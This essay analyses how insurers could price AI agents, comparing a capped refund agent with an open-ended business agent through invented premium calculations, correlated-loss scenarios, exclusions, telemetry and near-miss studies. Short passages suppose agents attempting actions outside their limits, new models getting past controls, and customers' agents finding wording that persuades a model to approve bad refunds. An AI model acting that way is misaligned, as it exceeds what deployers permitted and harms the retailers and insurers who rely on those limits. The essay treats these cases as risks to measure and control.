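Suppose both kinds of agent run on the same model, which has a 1% yearly chance of a serious defect (all figures for the pair are invented). In a year when the defect occurs, business agents cause an average loss of $500,000 each, while refund agents cause an average loss of $10,000 each because their limits still hold.

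An event in 2025 makes the smaller figure plausible. OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because the model had become sycophantic. If a similar update led the refund agent to wrongly approve 2% of a week's roughly 1,900 requests, at $250 each, the retailer would lose about $9,600. Every other retailer using the model could lose a similar amount that week.

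The insurer charges the expected loss plus half the limiting standard deviation. For the refund agent, the calculation is:

1. The expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $10,000, or $1,090.
2. The limiting standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) × ($10,000 − $1,000), or about $896.
3. The premium is $1,090 + $448, or about $1,540.

For the business agent, the expected loss is $14,900, the standard deviation is about $48,750, and the premium is about $39,300. The ratio between the premiums is about 26, compared with 10 without the shock.

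The loading pays for the capital the insurer needs in a shock year, when it owes $500,000 on each business policy and has collected only $39,300. It must get the other $460,700 or so from elsewhere, and the loading of $24,400 gives whoever supplies that money a return of about 5.3% a year. The refund agent's loading gives the same return on a much smaller sum.

If the defect also lets the refund agent exceed its limits, that agent would lose $500,000 in a shock year too. Its premium would rise to about $30,800, and the ratio between the two premiums would fall to about 1.3. The refund agent's losses would still be a tenth of the business agent's in 99 years out of 100, but a deployer who chose it would save less than a quarter of the business agent's premium.

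The table includes some cases in between.

| Refund agents in a shock year (all figures invented) | Refund agent's premium | Ratio to the business agent's $39,300 |
|---|---|---|
| All limits hold | $1,540 | 26 |
| Limits fail for 10% of agents in every shock | $4,470 | 8.8 |
| Each agent loses $100,000, the most its account holds | $6,920 | 5.7 |
| Limits fail for every agent in one shock out of ten | $9,480 | 4.1 |
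| Limits fail for every agent in every shock | $30,800 | 1.3 |

The second and fourth rows have the same expected loss, $1,580 a year, but the premium is more than twice as high in the fourth. Its failures happen at the same time, so the insurer needs far more capital. Even a small chance that all the limits fail at once removes much of the discount.

The insurer therefore needs to know whether a limit depends on the part that fails. A cap enforced outside the model should still work if the model has a defect, but a cap built into a popular refund product might fail for every customer using it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a vulnerability that affected all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed sensitive customer data. It also warns that agents increasingly move money through a handful of financial technology platforms.

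Correlated losses are a particular problem for task-bounded agents, because agents with the same task, tools and software are easier to price but also more likely to fail together. If refund agents had a 3% yearly chance of a shock instead of 1%, and their limits held, their premium would rise to only about $2,040. Similarity therefore raises the premium by a modest amount unless the limits share a weakness.

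### Premiums in simulated portfolios

Xu and colleagues tested whether different premium formulas would keep an insurer solvent. They counted a simulated portfolio as solvent if one period's premiums covered its claims and administrative costs, without outside capital or reinsurance.

| Weight on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (λ) | Solvent portfolios, premium without a tail charge | Solvent portfolios, premium with a tail charge |
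|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 23.8% |
| 1.0 | 4.5% | 79.8% |

Premiums without a tail charge left almost every portfolio insolvent, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the formula without the charge also discounts for collateral and can fall below expected loss. In the database example from section 5, it gives a premium of $3,732 against an expected loss of $6,453. An insurer that charges less than its expected losses will usually fail, whether or not the losses are correlated. In a better test, Xu and colleagues removed the tail charge from their own formula, and the share of solvent portfolios again fell to a few per cent, even when they raised the ordinary margin.

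A tail charge with a weight of 0.3 still left about three-quarters of portfolios insolvent, and no setting tested at that weight reached 95% solvency. Higher charges also drive away customers. Without human review or other controls, the share of simulated deployments worth insuring fell from 100% with no tail charge to 51.5% at a weight of 1.0.

These figures support charging for bad years, but they don't isolate the effect of a common shock, because the simulated losses include individual claims large enough to ruin a portfolio without any shared cause.

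The formula also ignores whether policies lose money at the same time, because its tail charge depends only on how much one policy might lose. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 refund agents, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim, at the $2,300 premium from section 1. It collects $23 million. If claims are independent, it pays about $10 million in a typical year. If all the agents fail together, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The formula gives the same premium in both cases. To price a common shock, the insurer has to calculate the loading from the whole portfolio, as in the worked example.

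### How many agents depend on the same company?

The three providers with over 80% of deployments are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Trout and colleagues also describe the figure as a share of the enterprise market for API access (paid access to a model through a company's own software), which is probably the safest description because it is the narrowest. They cite the same source for growth in enterprise spending, so the 80% may measure spending rather than the number of agents. If so, a bank that spends heavily on one model could count for as much as thousands of small retailers, although an insurer would have only one policy with the bank.

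Zhu likewise warns that reuse of a model can turn a seemingly local risk into one correlated across an insurer's portfolio. Spreading policies among providers reduces that risk, but only to a point. Suppose an insurer's business agents are split equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% chance of a shock. The limiting standard deviation falls by a factor of √3, and the premium drops from $39,300 to about $29,000. If refund agents' limits also fail in every shock, their premium drops to about $20,300, so business agents still cost only 1.4 times as much to insure.

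That calculation assumes that different companies' models fail independently. If the yearly shocks at any two providers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation falls only to √((1 + 2ρ) / 3) of its original value. At a correlation of 0.5, the business agent's premium would be about $34,800, so the insurer would lose more than half the benefit of using three providers. Models trained on similar text, or connected to the same tools, may well make some of the same mistakes. An insurer could measure this overlap by giving different models the same refund requests and counting how often they wrongly approve the same ones. Overall accuracy wouldn't be enough, because two models that are each 99% accurate could make identical mistakes or entirely different ones.

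Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well when a model stops responding, but it is much less useful when the model keeps responding and makes bad decisions, because nothing prompts the deployer to switch. The report itself notes that failing agents often look healthy while producing plausible but wrong results.

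### A precedent without AI

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at companies around the world. Trout and colleagues estimate total US losses at tens of billions of dollars. Delta Air Lines alone claimed about $500 million, a disputed figure that Xu and colleagues use to check the scale of their simulated losses.

Those are economic losses, and insurers pay only part of them. Across the economy, insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. At those rates, a $20 billion event would cost insurers between $200 million and $2 billion. This is only an illustration, because the 1% to 10% range describes cyber losses in general, not the CrowdStrike outage.

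CrowdStrike's software also had a narrow task and wide permissions, like a refund agent running on an administrator's account. It was designed to detect attacks, but it ran deep inside the operating system, where a mistake could crash the whole computer.

### Not every shock affects the pair in the same way

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists several causes of correlated loss, which the table applies to the invented pair. The effects on the price difference are inferred from how the agents work, because there are no claims data to test them.

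| Shared cause | Effect on the two agents | Likely effect on the price difference |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud or model provider goes offline | Both stop working | Depends on how much the retailer relies on each agent, not on its permissions |
| A court expands liability for AI errors | Existing types of claim cost more | Little change in the ratio if both agents' claims rise in proportion |
| An update makes a model less accurate | Both make more mistakes | Wider, if the refund agent's limits hold |
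| Malicious instructions spread from agent to agent | An attacker can misuse both agents' permissions | Wider, if the refund agent has much less access |
| A new model can defeat existing controls | The refund agent may get past its limits | Much narrower |

The last cause is new capabilities. Trout and colleagues use Anthropic's Mythos model to argue that these can change the risk for many policyholders at once, even without a defect. This would be the worst case for the refund agent in the worked example.

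Agents can also cause shared losses by interacting with one another. The business agent seems more exposed to this because it deals with suppliers, competitors and customers, but the refund agent could be exposed too, since customers may start using their own agents to request refunds. If those agents found wording that persuaded a popular model to approve bad claims, they could try it on every retailer that uses that model. The payment cap would limit the size of each refund but not the number of retailers affected.

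### Is accumulation risk manageable now?

Trout and colleagues think the risk of correlated losses is manageable for now. Insurers that cover AI exclude some shared failures and keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars, which their report calls "blunt (but effective)". Researchers have found most of the known shared vulnerabilities before criminals could exploit them at scale, and attacks that could work on nearly all agents have so far been demonstrations. Developers also rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden weakness has less time to cause losses than it would in a product used for decades.

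But the lack of a major loss so far is weak evidence. If the yearly chance of a shock were 1%, the chance of seeing none in three years would be 97%. Even at 10% a year, it would be 73%. Frequent rebuilding can also introduce a new weakness while removing an old one.

CSIS is more worried, arguing that no insurer has yet credibly priced the concentration of models and that a single failure could cause thousands of losses among otherwise unrelated policyholders. It compares the problem to terrorism or pandemic risk rather than ordinary liability.

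The more reassuring view applies best to specialist AI policies, which have low limits and can name the failures they exclude. But as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in silent coverage, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. These policies don't mention AI, so they have no AI exclusions for insurers to rely on. Insurers would also lose much of the protection of low limits if they met that report's goal of offering large companies billions of dollars of cover by 2030. The risk may therefore be manageable for specialist insurers but serious for the rest of the market.

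### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Trout and colleagues describe an exclusion for upstream failures as the most workable way to control accumulation risk today. Under such an exclusion, the policy doesn't pay for losses that come from the foundation model rather than the deployer's own software and settings. Their examples of upstream failures are hallucinations, outages and systemic defects.

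An exclusion that broad could remove most of the cover a deployer wants. If the refund agent misreads a receipt and pays a customer by mistake, the error probably comes from the model, even if no other retailer has a loss that day. An insurer worried about accumulation only needs to exclude failures that affect many policyholders, for example by applying the exclusion only when a minimum number of companies suffer losses from the same defect.

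Suppose the insurer excludes all shock-year losses and nothing else. The premiums before loading would fall to about $990 and $9,900, and the ratio would return to ten. But each deployer would bear the excluded losses, an expected $5,000 a year if a shared defect breaks the refund agent's limits. Adding that to the premiums brings the cost to $5,990 for the refund agent and $14,900 for the business agent, a ratio of about 2.5. The premiums would therefore exaggerate the difference in risk, as they do when an insurer excludes out-of-scope losses.

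The insurer also has to be able to enforce the exclusion when someone makes a claim, which generally means proving that it applies. Trout and colleagues think that without proper technical logs and controls, it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from the deployer's configuration. They expect badly supported exclusions to move the uncertainty from the policy wording to the claims process. If the insurer could prove the cause for only half of the business agent's shock-year losses, it would need a premium of about $24,300 instead of $9,900.

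A shared cause should be easier to prove when many losses occur at once, which is the case insurers fear most. If 1,000 retailers reported mistaken refunds within hours of the same model update, the pattern would be good evidence of a shared cause. But the insurer would have to know which model and version each retailer was using, and it might have to decide the first claims before the pattern became clear.

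This investigation is simpler for the refund agent. If the developer has kept the old version of the model available, an investigator could run the disputed requests through both the old and new versions with the same instructions and tools. If only the new version approved them, the update would be the likely cause. The business agent's decisions would be much harder to replay, for the same reasons that they are hard to test. An upstream exclusion would therefore be more predictable for the refund agent.

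A deployer left with an excluded loss could try to recover it from the model's developer, but developers often limit their liability by contract. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance is capped at roughly $300 million. If 10,000 business agents each caused a $500,000 loss, the total would be $5 billion.

### Who else could carry the loss?

Zhu recommends quota-share reinsurance, in which a reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the insurer's premiums and losses, while claims data are scarce. Taking the same share of both agents' policies doesn't change the ratio between their premiums. However, a reinsurer that also covers storms and earthquakes may need less additional capital for an AI shock, because the shock is unlikely to coincide with those disasters. If this halved the loading, the ratio would fall from 26 to about 21 when the refund agent's limits hold, and rise from 1.3 to about 1.5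 when they fail. Halving the loading therefore affects the price difference much less than whether the limits hold.

Trout and colleagues suggest that developers of advanced models form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, similar to the one US nuclear operators formed after the Three Mile Island accident. If the mutual paid for losses from shared defects, deployers' premiums would no longer need to cover those losses. Developers would probably recover the cost through the price of using their models. If they charged by usage, deployers would pay the same for two agents that used a model equally, even if one could do far more damage. To preserve the price difference, developers would have to charge more for riskier permissions.

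Trout and colleagues, like CSIS, look to government to help cover the largest losses. They think private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty, but would offer almost no cover for events above $50 billion. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that combines private insurance for nuclear accidents with a pool funded by reactor operators.

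Suppose a free government backstop paid the part of any shock-year loss above $100,000 per policy. A real backstop would more likely start paying once losses across the whole industry passed a set total, but a per-policy threshold makes the effect on the invented pair easier to see. The business agent's premium would fall from $39,300 to about $15,400. If the refund agent's limits held, its premium would stay at $1,540, and the ratio between the two premiums would fall from 26 to 10. Taxpayers would take on expected losses of $4,000 a year for each business agent and nothing for each refund agent, so the backstop would subsidise the open-ended agent.

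The government could avoid the subsidy by charging $4,000 a year for each business agent. A flat fee for every agent would make refund agents pay for protection they didn't need. But if the refund agents' limits failed in the same shock, they would need the backstop just as much, and $4,000 would be the right fee for them too. To set the right fees, the government would therefore have to know which limits would hold, and private insurers lack that same information.

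## What information would make different premiums possible?

To find out which limits hold, insurers need to know what each deployer allowed its agent to do, how much the agent did, and what losses followed. They need this information even for agents that never caused a claim. Much of it already exists in account settings, logs and claims files, but it belongs to different companies, few of which have a reason to combine it.

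### Six missing records

The last column of the table is a rough judgement, based on how often deployers change models and permissions.

| Information | Estimate it would improve | Who holds it | Does anyone collect it in 2026? | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims coded by permissions and task | Frequency and cost of claims in each class | Insurers and deployers | No shared collection | Slowly for costs under an enforced cap, faster for frequency |
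| Usage counts | Exposure | Model providers and deployers | Providers do; underwriters rarely | Within months |
| Model versions and dates of changes | How much weight old claims deserve | Model providers and deployers | In separate company records | At the next update |
| Attempted and blocked out-of-scope actions | The chance that an agent gets past its limits | Deployers and their software suppliers | Inside some companies | When the model or the control changes |
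| Test results matched to later claims | How well tests predict losses | Testers and insurers | No public example | After a few model versions |
| Maps of shared providers | Capital for correlated losses | Providers, cloud companies and deployers | Not systematically | Within months, as deployers switch |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a shared incident database and lists its main fields, such as the model, the type of harm, the estimated loss and the root cause. This preliminary list has no separate field for the agent's permissions or task. Investigators might be able to work these out from tool-call logs, but only case by case. The omission matters because AI losses vary so much. CSIS's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An average across such cases would not help an insurer price a refund agent.

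Usage is easier to count, but underwriters collected little data on it, according to a mid-2025 survey of 144 Lloyd's market participants that CSIS cites. Model providers typically bill by the volume of text, which is an imperfect measure of exposure. If a new model wrote twice as much reasoning for each refund, the retailer's apparent exposure would double while the number of refunds stayed the same. The retailer's own count of completed refunds would be more accurate.

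Dates matter because several things can change within days of each other. Suppose the retailer raises the refund agent's cap on 1 March, the provider updates the model on 8 March, and the agent makes a costly mistake on 10 March. An insurer that knew only what the retailer had declared when buying the policy would attribute the loss to the old cap and the old model.

Records of blocked actions would help insurers estimate e, the yearly probability that the refund agent causes a large loss outside its limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 refund agents make 2,000 out-of-scope attempts in a year, and the controls stop all but two. If both of those caused a large loss, e would be 0.2%. The insurer would also know that each agent tries about twice a year and that the controls fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Within weeks of a model update, the insurer could see whether agents were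 trying more often. However, the records would omit any successful attempt that nobody noticed, so the insurer would still need to test the controls.

To learn whether test scores predict losses, an insurer has to record each score when it sells the policy and compare it with later claims. It could do the same with questionnaire answers. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of coverage, according to CSIS.

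To account for correlated losses, Trout and colleagues want insurers to track what share of agents depends on the same model providers, cloud companies, tools and data sources. They write that nobody currently does this systematically. To help price the difference between bounded and open-ended agents, insurers would also have to track which products enforce the agents' limits. If 5,000 refund agents ran on three different models but one payment company enforced all their refund caps, a fault at that company could remove every cap at once.

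### What model providers could report

A model provider processes every request an agent sends to its model, so it already holds much of this information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers start with frequent audits and later get regular data, known as telemetry, through partnerships with model providers and cloud companies. The data might include:

- how much the agent uses the model, and how often it reaches its usage limits
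- which model versions it runs on
- which tools it calls, in what order, and how often it makes payments, runs code or changes outside systems
- whether the provider's content filters are on, and how often the provider blocks a request
- whether the agent stops for human approval when it should
- how the deployer structures its instructions, and how much text goes in and out
- anonymised summaries of what the agent produces

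Some of these could reveal that a deployment is drifting beyond its original use. The subjects of the summaries might change, but tool calls would often be a more direct sign. The refund agent handles about 8,300 requests a month. Suppose it uses a tool unrelated to refunds in 1% of requests in January and 8% in April (invented figures). The monthly count would rise from about 80 to more than 650, and an insurer would easily notice the increase. By contrast, if the agent had a 1% chance of a claim each year, the insurer would wait a century on average for one. The new tool might only look up addresses, so the insurer should ask about it before raising the premium.

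An insurer could use telemetry to track how both agents use their permissions, including how often the business agent makes large payments or changes code. Telemetry can detect drift from the task only for the refund agent, because almost any work could serve the business agent's task of raising profit.

Providers also can't see everything that affects an agent's risk. Their filters block content they consider dangerous, but the retailer's payment system enforces the refund agent's $250 cap, so a low rate of blocks by the provider isn't evidence that the cap works.

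### How an insurer prices automated miles

Motor insurance is the best precedent for this kind of telemetry, and at least one insurer uses such data to charge different rates for automated and human driving. In January 2026, the US insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge about 50% less for each mile a Tesla drives with its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software engaged, according to CollisionWeek's *Lemonade Launches Autonomous Vehicle Insurance With 50% Rate Reduction for Tesla FSD* (2026). The product began in Arizona, and in October Lemonade (2026) extended it to Teslas with older hardware, which run a different version of the software.

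The discount halves only the per-mile charge, not the base rate that customers also pay, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut*. To use invented figures, a driver who pays a base rate of $480 a year and 6 cents a mile for 10,000 miles would pay $1,080 in total. If FSD drives 6,000 of those miles at 3 cents each, the total falls to $900, a saving of 17%. Tesla's own insurance arm uses a less precise measure. Drivers whose cars cover most of their distance with FSD engaged can save at most 10%, and only on some parts of the policy.

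Lemonade could make the comparison because Tesla gave it access to data that insurers previously couldn't get. The car's data separate FSD miles from human ones and identify the software version. Exposure is measured in miles for both kinds of driving, and both can involve the same car and driver. Insurers also have decades of claims data on what an ordinary collision costs. *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) also links changes in the pricing of autonomous vehicles to insurers' access to carmakers' data.

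The 50% figure is still Lemonade's own estimate, and a large discount helps it attract Tesla owners. Drivers may also use FSD more on easy roads, which would make FSD miles look safer than they are. Lemonade's co-founder, Shai Wininger, told Reuters that the figure reflects a driver using the technology, not the technology driving by itself. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas after reports of traffic violations with FSD engaged.

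The standard levels of driving automation are closer to the distinction between bounded and open-ended agents than Lemonade's comparison of automated with human driving. As Weil and colleagues explain, a Level 4 car does all the driving but only within a limited service area, while a Level 5 car has no such limit. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes insurers charging for robotaxis by distance. These insurers could in principle compare claims per mile in service areas of different sizes.

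Agents have no natural equivalent of a mile, because emailing a supplier and issuing a refund are very different risks. But an insurer could copy the FSD switch by charging according to which permissions are on. Suppose, with invented figures, that the business agent takes 100,000 actions a year, 20,000 of them with access to payments and code. If the expected loss is 40 cents for each of those actions and 2.5 cents for each of the rest, the total is $10,000. If the retailer cut the actions with that access to 10,000 and the agent took as many actions overall, the expected loss would fall to $6,250. Pricing this way would give the retailer a reason to turn permissions off when the agent didn't need them, but the insurer would first have to estimate the expected loss for each kind of action.

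### Why companies might refuse to share

Activity logs contain customers' names, complaints and payment details. Anonymised monthly totals would protect customers' privacy, but an insurer can't match a total to a claim about 400 particular refunds. The retailer could instead keep the detailed logs, give each task a random code, and show the insurer only the relevant tasks after a claim.

Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing some items on the list than others. A software company's instructions to its agent may be a valuable part of its product, and a competitor could learn from their structure. An insurer needs these instructions much less than it needs permissions, usage and version dates, so it could leave them off the list.

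Cost is a bigger problem for small policies. If connecting one retailer's logs to an insurer's systems cost $1,000 a year (an invented figure), that would take more than 40% of the refund agent's $2,300 premium. If a model provider built one connection for $500,000 and 10,000 customers used it, the cost would be $50 each. Trout and colleagues favour partnerships with providers partly for this reason, and point out that similar arrangements with cloud companies let cyber insurers write smaller policies at a profit.

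Insurers may also want to keep their own data private, because the first to understand a new risk can make money from policies that others can't price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says US antitrust law doesn't stop them from pooling claims data and identifies competition as the main obstacle. It rightly argues that AI data lose their value too quickly to provide a lasting advantage, but this may not persuade an insurer to share. Even a six-month advantage is worth having, and by the time the insurer is willing to give the data away, the data may be too old to help anyone else. Several large cyber insurers eventually found a compromise in 2021, when they formed CyberAcuView, which analyses members' combined data and gives them the results.

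If telemetry is voluntary, the deployers who agree to it may be unusually careful. That could justify a discount for them, but an insurer that used their records to price everyone would underestimate the risk.

### How anaesthetists learned from pooled claims

The Closed Claims Project is a more ambitious example of information sharing. The American Society of Anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers started it in response to rising premiums in the 1970s. It collects confidential claims data to identify recurring causes of injury. This work led to the safety practices that earned anaesthetists lower premiums.

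*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and says the project is widely regarded as a major cause of the decline. Over the same period, the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Neither figure isolates the project's effect. Equipment and training could also have improved over those two decades, and the share of severe claims would fall if patients made more claims for minor injuries.

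For AI insurers, the project is a better model for finding causes than for setting prices. Claims files don't record the operations that went well, so insurers can't calculate a rate of injury from them alone. If a review of 50 agent claims showed that most of the large ones involved payments without a daily limit, insurers would have a good reason to require one. To work out a discount for the limit, they would also need to know how many agents had one and caused no claim.

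The other difference is that anaesthetists took about two decades to improve, much longer than a model usually stays in use. A project for agents would therefore do well to concentrate on permissions, which can outlast a model.

### Proposed and existing reporting duties

CSIS recommends in its 2026 paper that NIST run an incident database, state and federal officials review AI exclusions, Congress prepare a backstop for catastrophic losses, and governments license independent organisations that verify companies' AI controls.

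The database would have a voluntary part modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year about events that could have caused an accident. NASA removes identifying details, and those who report get some protection from enforcement. A mandatory part would cover severe AI incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, where companies have the most to lose from disclosure.

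CSIS expects actuaries to be able to estimate base rates once incidents accumulate by sector and use case, but they would also need a count of the agents in use. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies were using 600,000 refund agents and 20,000 open-ended agents, and that the database received 60 reports about refund agents and 20 about open-ended ones. Refund agents would have three times as many reports but a lower rate, 1 in 10,000 compared with 1 in 1,000. Voluntary reports could also rise because companies had become more willing to report.

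The review of exclusions could help supply the missing count. CSIS wants the review to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI explicitly, covers it silently or excludes it. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers report the number of policies with explicit AI cover, the premiums and the loss ratios. If insurers also reported whether each agent had a fixed list of tools and an enforced payment cap, regulators could publish separate claim rates for agents with and without these limits. Verification organisations could then check that the limits existed, although an underwriter could not work out how large a discount to give from a confirmed cap alone.

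Existing laws provide less of this information. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires developers of advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If insurers could see those reports, they might learn quickly about a dangerous fault and check how many policyholders used the affected model. But the duty to report falls on developers, so insurers wouldn't learn from the reports about a retailer's 400 mistaken refunds, the permissions that allowed them or how many similar agents worked properly. An audit of a developer would also miss the agent's payment cap, because the retailer sets it.

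The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but its rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Much of the information will go only to regulators, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the reporting requirement wouldn't cover it.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, doubt that insurers need this much help. They expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop as cyber insurance did, and point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. They may be right that cover will be available, but an insurer can sell it at a flat price without learning anything about an agent's scope. A larger market therefore wouldn't necessarily produce different prices for bounded and open-ended agents.

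### A study that varies scope

Better records would still leave some doubt about cause, because careful companies may be more likely to choose narrow agents. An insurer could reduce that doubt by running an experiment with a model provider and a group of retailers:

1. Sort the retailers into sets of four that use the same model version, work in the same sector and have similar transaction values. Measure those values before the study starts, since an agent with wide permissions may go on to make larger payments, and matching on those would hide part of the effect.
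2. Within each set, draw lots to give every retailer a different combination of goal and permissions. The goal is either to clear the refund queue or to raise profit, and the permissions are either the refund agent's or the business agent's.
3. Record usage, tool calls, version changes and near misses in a log that the agents can't alter.
4. After three months, turn each agent's near misses into a risk score and fix the method of calculation.
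5. Over the next year or more, compare the scores with paid losses. The people who assess the claims shouldn't know the scores.

The mixed combinations, such as a goal of raising profit with only the refund agent's permissions, would help insurers decide whether to base premiums on an agent's permissions, its goal or both. The study should include at least two models, because an effect found in only one might be specific to that model.

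Few retailers would agree to have an agent's access to their payments and code assigned at random. More realistically, an insurer could recruit retailers that already plan to widen an agent's permissions and randomly assign their starting dates. It could then compare retailers that had widened permissions with those still waiting. This would measure the effect of permissions well but provide little evidence about the effect of a broad goal.

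### Why near misses are faster, and how they could mislead

A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but didn't, such as a wrong refund that an employee cancels before the money leaves. Near misses give faster evidence than claims because they are much more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that the refund agent has 50 near misses a year and the business agent has 20. In three months, 100 of each would produce about 1,250 and 500 near misses. At yearly claim frequencies of 1% and 2%, the same 200 agents would produce fewer than one claim in total. Near misses from one agent may share a cause, so 1,250 of them may provide less information than 1,250 independent events, but still far more than no claims.

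An insurer can't simply treat near misses as small claims. In the same figures, the refund agent has 5,000 near misses for every claim, while the business agent has 1,000. An insurer that charged the same amount for each near miss would therefore charge the refund agent two and a half times as much as the business agent, even though the refund agent's claims are half as frequent and a fifth as costly.

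Controls also affect the number of near misses recorded. If the refund agent tries to pay $400, the payment system blocks the payment and records a near miss. If the business agent tries the same payment, it goes through and the log records an ordinary transaction. The study would need to apply the same standard to every proposed action in all four groups, whether or not the agent had permission to take it. Better monitoring would also find more near misses, even if the agent were no more dangerous.

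Deployers may stop looking for near misses if each one raises their premium. An insurer could avoid this by using pooled, anonymous near-miss reports to set rates for a whole class, but not to price individual deployers. Weil and colleagues suggest that insurers may one day cover liability arising from near misses. Such liability would put a price on dangerous behaviour before it caused harm, but it would also give companies another reason to hide it.

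The insurer could check in stages whether near misses predict paid losses. Within a few months, it could find out whether agents with more near misses cause more losses of a few hundred dollars. Checking the link to $100,000 claims would take much longer, since 400 agents with yearly claim frequencies of 1% to 2% would produce only four to eight claims a year. The insurer would also have to repeat the early check after each major model update, because a new model might make fewer small mistakes and still cause as many large losses.
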